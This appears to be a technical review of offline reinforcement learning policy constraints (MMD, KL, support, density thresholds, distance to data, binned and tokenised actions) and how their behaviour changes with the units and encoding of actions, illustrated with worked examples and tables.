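The first three rows all fit the description "BEAR with a bandwidth of 20 and a threshold of 0.05", yet the distance they permit varies by a factor of 180. Taken literally, d3rlpy's documented settings put no limit on a single action coordinate, because the permitted distance of 4.5 is more than the whole range. With six coordinates, moving from one corner of the range to the opposite corner would only just exceed the limit, with a squared MMD of 0.059.

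When MMD values are small, α must be large. Wu and colleagues searched fixed weights from 3 to 300 for MMD but from 0.1 to 10 for KL, which is consistent with the wide kernels they used. Kumar and colleagues also tried a mixture of Laplacian kernels with σ = 1, 10 and 50 on two robots, and found that it worked about as well as a single kernel and sometimes better. A mixture should be less sensitive to the unit, since at least one of its kernels is likely to have a suitable width, but Kumar and colleagues did not test this by rescaling the actions.

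### Bias from small samples

Averaged over random draws, BEAR's estimate is higher than the true squared MMD. Of the n² pairs in its first sum, n pair a sample with itself and have a similarity of exactly 1. The expected value of that term is therefore

(1/n) × 1 + (1 − 1/n) E k(x, x′) = E k(x, x′) + (1/n) [ 1 − E k(x, x′) ].

The same happens for β, so the average estimate is

MMD²(π, β) + (1/n) [ 1 − E k(x, x′) ] + (1/m) [ 1 − E k(y, y′) ].

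With four samples from each policy and σ = 1, the running example becomes:

| Unit | True squared MMD | Average estimate for π | Average estimate for an exact copy of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimetres | 0.0097 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Centimetres | 0.177 | 0.389 | 0.211 |
| Millimetres | 0.031 | 0.496 | 0.465 |

The estimate no longer falls when the log changes to millimetres. A limit of 0.05 on the average estimate would reject π in millimetres, but it would also reject an exact copy of the behaviour policy.

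This bias may explain why α kept rising when Wu and colleagues reran BEAR with Laplacian kernels. With σ = 20, four samples and a single coordinate in which β has a standard deviation of 1, an exact copy of β has an average estimated squared MMD of 0.027. That corresponds to an MMD of about 0.16, three times the limit. No other Gaussian policy brings this average below 0.02. If Wu and colleagues drew as few samples as BEAR does, α would have kept rising however well the policy imitated the data, unless the actions in the data varied very little.

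Leaving out the self-pairs would remove the bias, but the estimate would still be noisy and could be negative. optimiz-r quotes a general bound from Gretton and colleagues, who introduced MMD as a statistical test. For kernels that never exceed 1, the probability that the estimate exceeds the true squared MMD by more than t is at most exp( −t² nm / (8(n + m)) ). With four samples from each policy and t = 0.05, the bound is 0.9994, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 5% would take about 19,000 samples from each policy. BEAR averages over many states, which cancels much of the noise but not the bias.

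The β part of the bias is the same for every π, but the π part shrinks as π narrows and is zero when π is deterministic. The average estimate is therefore lowest for a policy narrower than β. The table gives the standard deviation of the normal policy with the lowest average estimate, assuming its mean is correct and β has a standard deviation of 1.

| Kernel | 4 samples each | 10 samples each | Exact MMD |
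|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Laplacian, very wide | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from the wide-bandwidth limit, in which the average estimate for the Gaussian kernel is

[ (m_π − m_β)² + V_π/n + V_β/m ] / σ².

For n = m = 1, the bracket is the same expression as squared W2 computed against one logged action at a time. Drawing more samples weakens the pull towards a deterministic policy but does not reverse it, because the true MMD barely changes with variance at this bandwidth. A program that uses a Gaussian kernel with σ = 20 in effect penalises the squared distance between mean actions, plus a small penalty for randomness.

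### Does a small sample make MMD a support constraint?

Kumar and colleagues wanted to constrain which actions π may use, but not how often it uses them, and argued that MMD computed from a few samples roughly does this. They supported this with one-dimensional simulations, estimating the MMD between a normal distribution and itself, and between that distribution and a uniform one over roughly the same range. With up to about ten samples, the estimate was slightly lower for the uniform distribution than for the normal distribution with itself. When they widened the uniform distribution to ±4 standard deviations, its MMD was clearly higher. They concluded that minimising the estimate would push a policy to cover β's range without copying its density.

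The bias formula reproduces most of this pattern but suggests a different interpretation. The table uses a very wide Laplacian kernel, for which squared MMD is the energy distance divided by σ. β is standard normal, and the last column assumes four samples from each policy.

| Policy | Energy distance from β | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β itself | 0 | 0.564 |
| Uniform from −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.008 | 0.540 |
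| Uniform from −2 to 2 | 0.033 | 0.648 |
| Uniform from −4 to 4 | 0.455 | 1.404 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.63 | 0.048 | 0.507 |

The uniform distribution from −1.5 to 1.5 has a lower estimated MMD to β than β itself does, and this would remain true with up to 16 samples. But its standard deviation is only 0.87, and a still narrower normal distribution has an even lower estimate. The estimate is low because the distribution is narrow, not because it covers β's range. Kumar and colleagues also report a slightly lower value for the range from −2 to 2 than for β itself. The formula gives a higher value than for β, including with a Gaussian kernel of σ = 1, so their result may be sampling noise.

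The first half of their theoretical argument, about policies inside the support, is sound because a small sample from β looks much like a small sample from a distribution that uses only some of β's actions, so no test on a few samples can reliably separate them. The second half gives a lower bound on the MMD estimate for a policy that places probability outside the support. If that probability is p, they put the irreducible MMD at p times the square root of an average similarity between β's actions and the most remote point of β's support.

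That bound fails for the glass because a wide kernel cannot distinguish a gap in the data from the data around it. Going straight ahead is entirely outside the support, so p = 1, and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 20 cm gives an average similarity of 0.99. The bound would put MMD at about 1, but no sample of actions from the data gives an MMD above 0.1.

Kumar and colleagues also compared sample sizes in training and found that four samples gave slightly better returns than ten, averaged over Hopper and Walker2d. They take this as support for their reading, but a stronger preference for narrow policies would produce the same result, since a policy that concentrates on the best of β's actions usually gets higher returns than one that copies their full spread. The small sample does relax the demand that π be as random as β, as they intended and as a support constraint would, but only for policies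 that stay near the middle of β's actions.

### Data with two peaks

In BRAC+, Zhang and colleagues accept that MMD works when the data have a single peak, but object to using it on data from several distinct policies. In their example, 30% of β's actions come from a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.3, and 70% come from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The learned policy is normal with a fixed standard deviation of 0.2, so only its mean can move. They report that MMD is lowest when this mean is around zero, between the peaks, where β has almost no density.

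They state that they used a Laplacian kernel, but the formula does not give this result with the parameters they list. In the gap, the similarity to each peak is an exponential function of the policy's mean. Both curves are convex, so their sum is largest at one end of the gap, not in the middle. The lowest MMD is then inside the larger peak for every bandwidth, at a mean between about 1.7 and 2.

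With a wide Gaussian kernel, however, MMD does favour a policy centred in the gap between β's peaks. At σ = 20, the best mean is about 0.8, the mean of all β's actions, where β's density is about 6% of its value at the larger peak. A KL constraint avoids the gap, because KL is 3.7 for a policy centred on 0.8 and only 0.85 for one centred on 2. MMD also avoids it if the Gaussian kernel is narrow enough. The best mean is still about 0.9 at σ = 5, but it is 2.0 at σ = 1. Dividing all the action codes by 20 while leaving σ at 1 would put the best mean back in the gap.

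In BEAR itself, the clone can cause the same failure whichever kernel is used. If half the latent actions are at −2 and half at 2, a single normal distribution fitted to them has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so its density is highest in the gap. Matching samples from this clone would move π into the gap. Avoiding this requires a clone that can represent both peaks, such as Zhang and colleagues' conditional VAE, and a bandwidth smaller than the distance between the peaks.

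## Support constraints: exact support, density thresholds and distance to the data

A support constraint limits which actions the learned policy π may take, but not how often it takes them. Kumar and colleagues motivate it with data from a nearly uniform behaviour policy β. Suppose β chooses each of 100 actions equally often and the data show clearly which one is best. A policy that always chooses that action has a KL divergence from β of log 100, or about 4.6. A support constraint allows this policy, but a KL limit of ε = 0.1 only lets π raise the best action's probability from 1% to about 8%, so π stays almost as random as the data.

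Demonstrations of uneven quality cause a milder form of the same problem. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey et al., 2026) argues that a robot policy held close to its demonstrations keeps their slow and imprecise movements along with the good ones. If 5% of the demonstrations are fast, a policy that always moves fast has a KL divergence of at least log 20, or about 3.0, from the demonstrations.

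*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound to support the complaint that a KL constraint ties the learned policy π to the quality of the data. If KL(π, β) is at most 2ε, the expected return of π exceeds that of the behavior policy β by at most 2 R_max √ε / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward. The bound restricts improvement only when the KL limit is extremely tight. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, and the bound already permits an improvement of 100 at a KL of 0.00005.

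A KL penalty allows π to concentrate on one action if the penalty's weight α is small enough. If Q is 1 higher for the best of the 100 actions than for the rest, the optimal policy under the penalty takes that action 2.7% of the time at α = 1 and 99.6% of the time at α = 0.1.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *ReFORM*, accept this but warn that a small α exposes the policy to errors from out-of-distribution actions. Suppose β takes a further action once in a million decisions, and the network wrongly estimates that action's Q as 2 higher than the Q of the ordinary actions. At α = 1, π takes it less than once in 100,000 decisions. At α = 0.1, π takes it 69% of the time.

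That warning about weak KL penalties is fair, but it applies equally to a constraint that allows every action with nonzero probability under β. The one-in-a-million action is inside the support, and since it has the highest estimated Q, π would always choose it. With finitely many actions, the KL-penalised policy approaches the same choice as α goes to zero. Excluding such actions requires a limit on how rare an action can be or how far it can be from the data, and the encoding can affect both.

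### Exact support

The exact support of β is the set of actions a for which every neighbourhood of a has positive probability under β. A one-to-one re-encoding F that is continuous in both directions maps each neighbourhood of a to a neighbourhood of F(a) with the same probability under F#β. F therefore maps the support of β onto the support of F#β. If π stays inside β's support in one encoding, it does so in the other, and the constraint has no threshold to retune.

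Whether an encoding is continuous affects only the edges of the support. Suppose β spreads its wrist orientations evenly from −10° up to, but not including, 0°. If angles are encoded from −180° to 180°, 0° is in the support because β puts probability on orientations arbitrarily close to it. If they are encoded from 0° up to 360°, the same data fill the range from 350° to 360°, far from the code 0, so 0° is not in the support.

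ReFORM proves that any finite limit on KL(π, β) keeps π inside the exact support, but a positive limit on W2 does not, unless the support already contains every action. In the example of the recalibrated elbow sensor, π's 30.0° is only 0.1° from the logged angle but outside the support, so the recalibration makes π violate an exact support constraint, just as it makes π violate any finite KL limit.

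A finite dataset does not determine the exact support. A thousand logged displacements could come from a β that can produce only those values or from one that can produce any value. Fitting a model of β doesn't solve this, because if the model is a normal distribution, its support includes every action and the constraint excludes none.

ReFORM gets around this by choosing a model with bounded support:

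1. It trains a flow to imitate the data, starting from noise spread uniformly over a ball of fixed radius instead of normally distributed noise.
2. It treats the set of actions that this flow can produce as the support of β.
3. It trains a second flow to generate noise that leads to actions with a high Q. This flow reflects at the surface of the ball, so its noise never leaves the ball.

The final action always comes from the first flow, so π satisfies the constraint by construction, and there is no penalty weight to tune. SCORE, a method by Yu and colleagues, also steers the noise of a frozen flow, but it trains in a simulator instead of on a fixed dataset.

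However, a flow can also produce actions outside the support. It maps a ball of noise continuously to actions, and because the ball is connected, the set of actions is connected too. If some movements in the data pass a glass on the left and others pass it on the right, a one-dimensional flow that produces both must also produce every movement in between, including the one that hits the glass. Imitation makes these in-between movements rare by mapping very little of the noise to them, but the second flow can still choose that noise if Q is too high for them.

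Earlier noise-steering methods start from normal noise z and limit its size. With one-dimensional actions, an exact flow maps higher values of z to higher actions, so keeping z between −2 and 2 allows the central 95% of β's actions under any increasing one-to-one encoding. The action's units don't matter because the limit is set in terms of probability. With several action coordinates, the flow itself can depend on the encoding. ReFORM reports that performance is quite sensitive to the limit on z and that the best value varies between tasks and datasets.

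### Density thresholds

Many papers on support constraints use a different definition. In the theory behind BEAR, Kumar and colleagues consider the set Π_ε of policies that never take an action whose density β(a | s) is below ε. This excludes the one-in-a-million action, but a density is probability per unit of action code, so ε has units too. In the running example, where β is normal with a standard deviation of 1 cm, ε = 0.05 gives:

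| Unit | Highest density of β | Allowed displacements | Share of β's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimetres | 3.99 | Up to 2.96 cm either way | 99.7% |
| Centimetres | 0.399 | Up to 2.04 cm either way | 95.8% |
| Millimetres | 0.0399 | None | 0% |

Multiplying one action coordinate by c divides every density by c, so dividing the density threshold ε by c keeps the same set of allowed actions. If several coordinates are rescaled, ε has to be divided by the product of their factors. For an arm with six coordinates, changing them all from centimetres to millimetres means dividing ε by a million. This correction works even when the factors differ between coordinates, a change that no single threshold can correct for in a Wasserstein constraint.

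A nonlinear code changes which actions have higher density. If the log stores the tanh of the displacement, β's density is 0.40 at 0 cm and rises to 0.77 at about 1.9 cm on either side, because tanh packs large displacements closely together. A threshold of 0.5 then allows displacements between 0.73 and 2.89 cm in either direction, which excludes keeping the hand still and more than half of the actions β takes. Lowering ε doesn't recover the original set, since any threshold low enough to allow 0 cm also allows every displacement up to 3.1 cm in either direction.

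Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, study methods that flag data as unusual when their density is low. They argue that whether something is unusual should not depend on an invertible change of description. Density thresholds violate this principle even when the density is known exactly. For example, replacing each displacement by its percentile under β gives every action a density of 1, so a threshold allows all actions or none. Other invertible maps can reverse the density ranking. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anyone using a density threshold should state the prior knowledge that makes one description the right one. In offline learning, this means justifying the choice of action encoding.

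Capping the density ratio π/β avoids this problem, but it also limits how often π can choose an allowed action, and a support constraint is meant to leave that frequency unrestricted.

### BEAR's guarantee

Kumar and colleagues use Π_ε to bound a concentrability coefficient, C(Π), which measures how much more often policies in a set Π can visit some states than the data do. It equals 1 if Π contains only the policy that produced the data, and can be infinite if a policy in Π reaches states that the data lack. The coefficient multiplies the fresh errors in Q in their bound on the final policy's loss of return. Their result is

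C(Π_ε) ≤ C(β) × [ 1 + γ (1 − ε) / ( (1 − γ) f(ε) ) ]

where f(ε) is the lowest frequency with which β visits any state that policies in Π_ε can reach. A higher ε shrinks the set of policies and so the possible mismatch with the data, but it may also exclude the best actions, and the bound on the return charges for that separately.

The proof treats ε as a probability when it bounds the total variation between β and any policy in Π_ε by 1 − ε. This bound is correct for discrete actions, because every allowed action has probability at least ε under β. It fails for continuous actions, because a policy that always takes one exact action has a total variation of 1 from any β with a density, whatever ε is. The formula itself also fails when actions are encoded as small enough numbers. In decimetres, ε = 2 still allows displacements up to about 1.2 cm, but at γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is negative,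 which is impossible for C.

The theorem also assumes that f(ε) is positive, which is natural for finitely many states but a strong assumption for a robot's continuous states. Even in the finite case, the bound is loose. If policies in Π_ε can reach 1,000 states, f(ε) is at most 0.001, and with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 the factor in brackets is at least 89,000. The bound shows that the mismatch is finite but is little help in judging whether a particular ε is safe.

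A second, more informal argument for the threshold rests on Kumar and colleagues' expectation that an expressive network will have moderate error wherever it has seen data, almost regardless of how much. This supports a boundary between seen and unseen actions, but doesn't determine the density at which to draw it. BEAR doesn't set a density threshold either, because it replaces membership of Π_ε with a limit on MMD estimated from a few samples. A conference reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper asked whether this limit was consistent with the definition of Π_ε, and the two do constrain different things.

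### Penalties on log density

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the density of β directly. Their algorithm, SPOT, has a deterministic policy, π(s), and starts from the requirement that log β( π(s) | s ) exceed log ε in every state. As there are too many states to enforce this one by one, SPOT constrains the average over states and then turns the constraint into a penalty. It trains the policy to maximise

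E over states in the dataset of [ Q(s, π(s)) + λ log β( π(s) | s ) ].

Both steps change the constraint. An average limit with ε = 0.05 allows a density of 0.01 in one state if the density in another is 0.35, because the average of the two log densities corresponds to a density of 0.059, which is above ε. The penalty also differs between actions that are all well inside the support. If β takes a good action 5% of the time and a worse one 95% of the time, SPOT selects the good one only if its Q is higher by at least λ log 19, or 2.9λ.

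*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a grid in which an agent must choose correctly between "right" and "down" at every step. β makes the correct choice less often as the agent gets closer to the goal. Under a KL penalty, the learned policy also became less likely to choose correctly. SPOT chose correctly while the correct action was fairly common in the data, then switched to the common wrong one.

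A change of unit doesn't affect SPOT's optimum at all. If F re-encodes the actions and J(a) is its Jacobian matrix, the penalty term becomes

λ log β̃( F(a) | s ) = λ log β(a | s) − λ log |det J(a)|.

For a linear map the last term is the same for every action, so the best action stays the same without any change to λ, even if each coordinate has its own factor. In the running example, with Q rising by 2 per centimetre and λ = 2, SPOT's best displacement is 1 cm in every unit. SPOT also divides Q by its average size, so λ needs no correction for the scale of rewards either. (This assumes that the program knows β's density. SPOT estimates it with a conditional VAE, and if the decoder has a fixed standard deviation, the log density contains a squared distance in action units.)

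After a nonlinear map, the extra term varies with the action and pulls the policy towards regions that the code compresses. In the tanh code, the expression to maximise becomes

2a − a² + 4 log cosh a

plus a constant, with a still in centimetres. Its maximum is at about 3.0 cm. Changing the code has tripled the movement and taken it to a place that only 0.14% of β's actions exceed. Retuning λ can't bring it back to 1 cm, because the best displacement stays above 1.9 cm for every positive λ.

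The entropy term in KL cancels this shift, but SPOT's policy is deterministic and has no such term. The shift also doesn't cancel for a stochastic policy whose standard deviation is fixed in the new encoding, because its entropy is then constant and the KL penalty reduces to a penalty on average log density.

Gao and colleagues' method, OSC, uses a flat penalty. It subtracts nothing for actions with log β above log ε and a fixed λ for the others, so it treats rare and common actions inside the boundary alike. However, the threshold depends on units again, whereas SPOT's penalty does not. OSC also needs an accurate density near the boundary, where a small error can switch the whole penalty on or off. It replaces the jump with a steep sigmoid so that gradients can pass through, and it replaces −log β with a diffusion model's error in predicting noise added to the action. Since the size of this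 noise is fixed in code units, changing the units doesn't simply shift the error by a constant.

Dividing by β's density leads to a related problem. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization* describes InAC, a 2023 method that imitates logged actions, weighting each by exp(A/α − log β), where A is the advantage, an action's value relative to the state's average.

The second term cancels the frequency of each action in the data, so, as that 2026 paper notes, π becomes proportional to exp( A/α ) on β's support and zero elsewhere. The support doesn't depend on the code, but for continuous actions the distribution inside it does. If the support runs from −2 to 2 cm and all advantages are equal, InAC spreads π evenly over the codes. Half of its movements are longer than 1 cm when actions are encoded in centimetres, but only 21% are with the tanh code.

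### Distance to the data

The remaining rules directly limit how far an action can be from a logged action or from one generated by a model of the data.

Fujimoto and colleagues' BCQ algorithm draws actions from a generative model of β, adjusts each one and executes the result with the highest Q. A second network chooses the adjustments, which must lie between −Φ and Φ. If Φ equals the full range of the action, BCQ can choose any action, so the constraint disappears. When Fujimoto and colleagues varied Φ on a task with expert data, larger values led the agent to overestimate poor actions and move further from the data.

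Φ has the same units as the encoded actions. Suppose Φ is 0.05 and each joint's range is encoded as −1 to 1. A shoulder with a range of ±90° may then deviate by up to 4.5° from a generated action, and an elbow with a range of ±10° by up to 0.5°. If the log records actions in degrees instead and Φ stays at 0.05, both joints may deviate by only 0.05°. Restoring the old limits requires a separate Φ for each joint, multiplied by that joint's conversion factor.

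One version of SCORE has the same structure. Pure noise steering confines the robot to actions that the frozen flow can produce. This version adds a small correction to the flow's output for precision, and Yu and colleagues call the result a soft support constraint. The correction is measured in action coordinates, so its limit needs the same conversion as Φ.

Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the distance to the nearest logged example, and let that example come from a different state. For a state s and a proposed action a, their method, PRDC, computes

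d(s, a) = min over (ŝ, â) in the dataset of √( w² ‖s − ŝ‖² + ‖a − â‖² )

where w sets how much a difference in state counts. With a very large w, PRDC only considers examples from the same state and resembles imitation. With w near zero, any action from anywhere in the dataset will do.

Changing the units of the actions can therefore change which example is nearest. Suppose w = 2 and the policy proposes 1 cm. One example has the same state and an action of 4 cm, so its distance is 3. Another has a state 1 unit away and an action of 2 cm, so its distance is 2.24, and PRDC pulls the policy towards 2 cm. In decimetres the distances are 0.3 and 2.00, and PRDC pulls the policy towards 4 cm. Changing the penalty's overall weight can't undo this, but multiplying w by the same factor as the actions and then adjusting the overall weight can.

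Ran and colleagues prove that if d never exceeds ε, the Q-value of π's action is within ((K + 2)/w + 1)Lε of the Q-value of any action that β supports, where L is the steepest slope of Q and K limits how quickly β changes between states. Taken literally, this can't hold when β takes both good and bad actions in a state, because if π copies one logged action exactly, ε is zero and the theorem would give every action that β supports in that state the same Q-value. The result makes sense for a deterministic β, which has only one supported action in each state.

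Mao and colleagues' method, ANQ, only allows actions within a set radius of a logged action in the current state. The radius is ε exp( −κA ), where A is the logged action's advantage and κ sets how strongly the advantage affects the radius, so ANQ searches more widely around poor actions than around good ones. Multiplying the actions by c requires multiplying ε by c to keep the same constraint, while κ stays the same. Unequal or nonlinear rescaling changes the shape of the neighbourhoods, and no choice of ε can undo that.

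Mao and colleagues also show that, with enough data, the union of these neighbourhoods approximates the exact support. For β uniform over a single coordinate from −1 to 1, a radius of 0.1 and 95% confidence, about 240 logged actions in the same state are sufficient under their theorem. With six coordinates, the number is more than a trillion. Fewer may be enough, but a dataset with continuous states normally has one logged action per state. ANQ's allowed set is then a single ball, and its radius matters far more than how closely it resembles the support.

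### What recent papers mean by support

You can't tell from the label "support constraint" which of these rules a method uses. Mao and colleagues define support by a density threshold when comparing earlier methods, but their approximation theorem concerns exact support. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which fine-tunes a language model to answer customer reviews, describes support as nonzero probability but implements the constraint with a log-density term from a VAE.

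The table classifies methods from 2025 and 2026 by what they constrain. The last column gives the correction when each of the d action coordinates is multiplied by c, assuming that any model of β fits equally well in both encodings.

| Method | Rule | Notion of support | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFORM | Bounded noise passes through a flow | Exact support, approximately | None |
| SCORE, noise steering only | Chosen noise passes through a frozen flow | Exact support of the flow | None |
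| SCORE, with added correction | The same, plus a small change to the action | Exact support plus distance | Multiply the limit on the change by c |
| OSC | Fixed penalty where β's density is below ε | Density threshold | Divide ε by c to the power d |
| ANQ | Stay within a radius of a logged action | Distance to the data | Multiply the radius by c |

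## Discretised and tokenised actions

Binning merges all the actions in a bin, so a robot's control program has to turn each bin back into a single action, usually the one at the bin's centre.

Coarse bins can therefore hide the departures that a constraint is meant to prevent. In the glass example, a bin from −2.5 to 2.5 cm gives every logged movement the same code, whether it passes 2 cm to the left or right of the glass. A policy that always outputs this code has a KL, a Wasserstein distance and an MMD of zero from the behaviour policy β, and it stays inside β's support, but the arm moves to the centre of the bin and hits the glass. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) warn in *Action-Quantized Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Skill Learning* that coarse bins can merge in-distribution and out-of-distribution actions. Fine bins avoid this, but the number of combinations grows quickly,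 and 256 bins for each of seven joints give about 7 × 10¹⁶.

### KL and the width of the bins

For binned actions, KL is a sum over bins,

KL(π, β) = Σᵢ πᵢ log( πᵢ / βᵢ )

where πᵢ and βᵢ are the probabilities that the two policies give to bin i. By the data-processing inequality, the sum never exceeds the continuous KL, and splitting a bin can only raise it. For smooth, overlapping policies it approaches the continuous value from below as the bins shrink. If log(π/β) changes at a rate of g per unit of action, narrow bins of width h lose about g²h²/24. In the running example g is 1 per centimetre, so bins of 1 cm lose about 0.04 of the KL of 0.5, and bins of 0.1 cm lose about 0.0004.

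A deterministic policy behaves differently, because its continuous KL from a normal β is infinite. If it always chooses an action a in bin i, its binned KL is −log βᵢ. A narrow bin has βᵢ ≈ h β(a), which gives

KL ≈ log(1/h) − log β(a).

The table compares the running example's learned policy π with a policy that always leaves the hand at 0 cm. In every row, one bin is centred on 0 cm.

| Bin width (cm) | KL of π | KL of "always 0" |
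|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 3.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 5.52 |
| Continuous | 0.5 | infinite |

The policy "always 0" is closer to β than π is when the bins are 3 cm wide, but π is closer when they are 1 cm or less. A limit ε chosen on one grid may therefore have no equivalent on another.

The effect of a given α also depends on the grid resolution. At α = 1, the expected Q of "always 0" must exceed that of β by about 3.2 to offset its penalty on the 0.1 cm grid, and by about 5.5 on the 0.01 cm grid. The penalty for π is the same on both. Resolution matters less if training can choose any stochastic policy, because the optimum πᵢ ∝ βᵢ exp(Qᵢ/α) spreads over neighbouring bins much as β does and converges as the bins shrink. Among deterministic policies, log(1/h) is a shared constant, which leaves the penalty on −log β(a) that SPOT uses.

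With several coordinates, the sums become large. Suppose β is uniform over 256 bins in each of seven coordinates. A deterministic policy then has a KL of 7 × log 256, or about 38.8 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). With 16 bins per coordinate, the KL is about 19.4 nats, so the finer grid doubles the penalty at the same α.

Binning makes KL more tolerant of small recalibrations, though not reliably. If the bins are 1° wide and centred on whole degrees, the recalibrated elbow reading of 30.1° and π's 30.0° fall in the same bin and KL is zero. If a bin boundary lies at 30.05°, KL is infinite. With randomly placed boundaries, the two readings would fall in different bins 10% of the time.

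### Three ways to measure distance between bins

The effect of binning on a Wasserstein distance depends on what the ground metric does with the bins. If each bin keeps the coordinates of its centre, little changes. Let δ be the largest distance that binning moves any action. Moving π onto its binned version costs at most δ, and the same is true of β, so by the triangle inequality

|W1(F#π, F#β) − W1(π, β)| ≤ 2δ.

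In one dimension, δ is half the bin width, so using 0.1 cm bins changes W1 by at most 2δ, or 0.1 cm. With d coordinates and equal bins of width h, δ is h√d/2, or 0.13 cm for seven coordinates and 0.1 cm bins.

If bins are treated as labels, with distance 1 between any two different labels, W1 equals total variation. The expected distance moved under a transport plan is then the probability that the plan changes an action's label. An optimal plan leaves in place the probability that both policies give to the same bin, Σᵢ min(πᵢ, βᵢ), and moves the rest, which is the total variation. Squared W2 has the same value, because squaring leaves distances of 0 and 1 unchanged. Like KL, the constraint is invariant under relabelling and does not depend on how far apart the actions are.

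A third possibility is to use the difference between bin numbers as the distance. For equal-width bins in one dimension, this only changes the unit, since a shift of 1 cm is 10 bins at a width of 0.1 cm and 100 bins at 0.01 cm. If the numbers are arbitrary, changing them can reverse which of two policies is closer to β. Suppose β always opens the gripper, policy A always holds and policy B always closes. Numbering open, hold and close as 0, 1 and 2 puts A at distance 1 from β and B at distance 2, while numbering them 2, 0 and 1 swaps these distances.

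Giving each combination of several coordinates a single number causes a less obvious version of this problem. With 16 bins each for a shoulder and an elbow, numbered from 0, the code might be 16 × shoulder + elbow. Moving by one bin then changes the code by 16 at the shoulder but only by 1 at the elbow. Worse, codes 15 and 16 are neighbours, although the first puts the elbow at the top of its range and the second at the bottom.

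The effect of binning on MMD also depends on whether the kernel takes the bins' coordinates or their numbers as input. With coordinates, binning changes MMD by at most 2δ/σ for a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, where δ is the furthest that binning moves any action. The bound for a Laplacian kernel is 2√(2δ/σ), which shrinks more slowly as δ decreases. With bin numbers, σ is measured in bins, and renumbering the bins can change MMD.

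With labels, every pair of different bins has the same similarity κ, and the formula for squared MMD reduces to

MMD² = (1 − κ) Σᵢ (πᵢ − βᵢ)².

Relabelling leaves this sum unchanged, but a finer grid changes it. For two smooth policies, each difference πᵢ − βᵢ shrinks in proportion to the bin width h, while the number of bins grows in proportion to 1/h, so the sum falls in proportion to h. The next table uses the same two policies, with κ = 0 for MMD. Each cell gives the value for π, then the value for "always 0".

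| Bin width (cm) | W1 between bin centres | W1 between labels (total variation) | Squared MMD between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.24, 0.13 | 0.095, 0.027 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.76 | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.11, 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.38, 0.96 | 0.012, 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.0012, 0.99 |

Only the distance between bin centres ranks the two policies in the same order throughout. On a fine grid, an MMD computed from bin labels is close to zero for any two smooth policies, and it is almost the same for every deterministic policy compared with a smooth behaviour policy β.

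### Several codes for one action

When an action has several codes, like the wrist orientation logged as −10° or 350°, KL between codes is at least as large as KL between actions, because decoding merges the duplicates. The chain rule for KL gives the exact difference:

KL over codes = KL over actions + E over a ~ π of KL( π(code | a), β(code | a) ).

The last term penalises π for encoding an action differently from β. In text, the same string can often be split into tokens in several ways. Suppose a language model can write "unhappy" as one token (a word or word fragment from its vocabulary) or as "un" followed by "happy", and β uses the second form 1% of the time. A policy that always uses the second form incurs a penalty of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, even though the text is identical.

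The extra penalty from having several codes for one action disappears at the unrestricted optimum of a KL-penalised objective. Q is the same for every code of an action, so the factor exp(Q/α) leaves β's proportions among those codes unchanged. A deterministic policy still incurs the extra penalty because it must choose one code. An entropy bonus computed over codes causes a different error by favouring actions with many codes. If two actions have equal Q but one has four codes and the other has one, a policy that maximises expected Q plus entropy chooses the first action 80% of the time.

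Duplicate codes for the same action can affect a Wasserstein distance or an MMD unless the ground metric or kernel treats them as identical. A support constraint on codes can exclude an action that β often takes if π represents it with a code absent from the data.

Splitting a code into several tokens does not change the total KL, as long as each code still has exactly one token sequence. For example, a bin number from 0 to 255 can be one token or eight binary digits. If β is uniform and π always chooses one bin, KL is log 256 in the first case and 8 × log 2 in the second, both about 5.5 nats. Other divergences lack this property when summed over tokens. Total variation is 0.996 for the single token but 0.5 for each binary digit, or 4 in total.

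### A learned codebook for offline control

Luo and colleagues avoid an enormous grid by learning a small set of codes. Their method, SAQ, trains an encoder that maps a state and an action to a vector, then replaces the vector with the nearest code in a codebook. A decoder maps the code and the state back to an action, so the same code can produce different movements in different states. Offline training then uses the codes as actions.

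With so few actions, some constraints can be computed without sampling. Luo and colleagues combined SAQ with BRAC, Wu and colleagues' method of penalising divergence from β. They trained a network to output β's probability for each code in a given state, and computed KL by summing over all codes. They also combined SAQ with IQL and with CQL, which lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions. For discrete actions, CQL's penalty is the average of −log π over the logged actions, where π is proportional to exp Q. This equals KL(β, π), with the expectation under β, plus a constant.

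The table gives average D4RL scores before and after adding the codebook. The Adroit tasks use a simulated hand.

| Method | Locomotion | Antmaze | Adroit | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAC | 64.2 → 67.0 | 18.8 → 29.5 | 23.9 → 40.1 | 15.8 → 36.1 |
| IQL | 75.1 → 76.7 | 55.3 → 55.9 | 20.3 → 22.8 | 50.8 → 58.6 |
| CQL | 75.6 → 77.4 | 55.2 → 56.9 | 10.6 → 21.4 | 48.7 → 65.9 |

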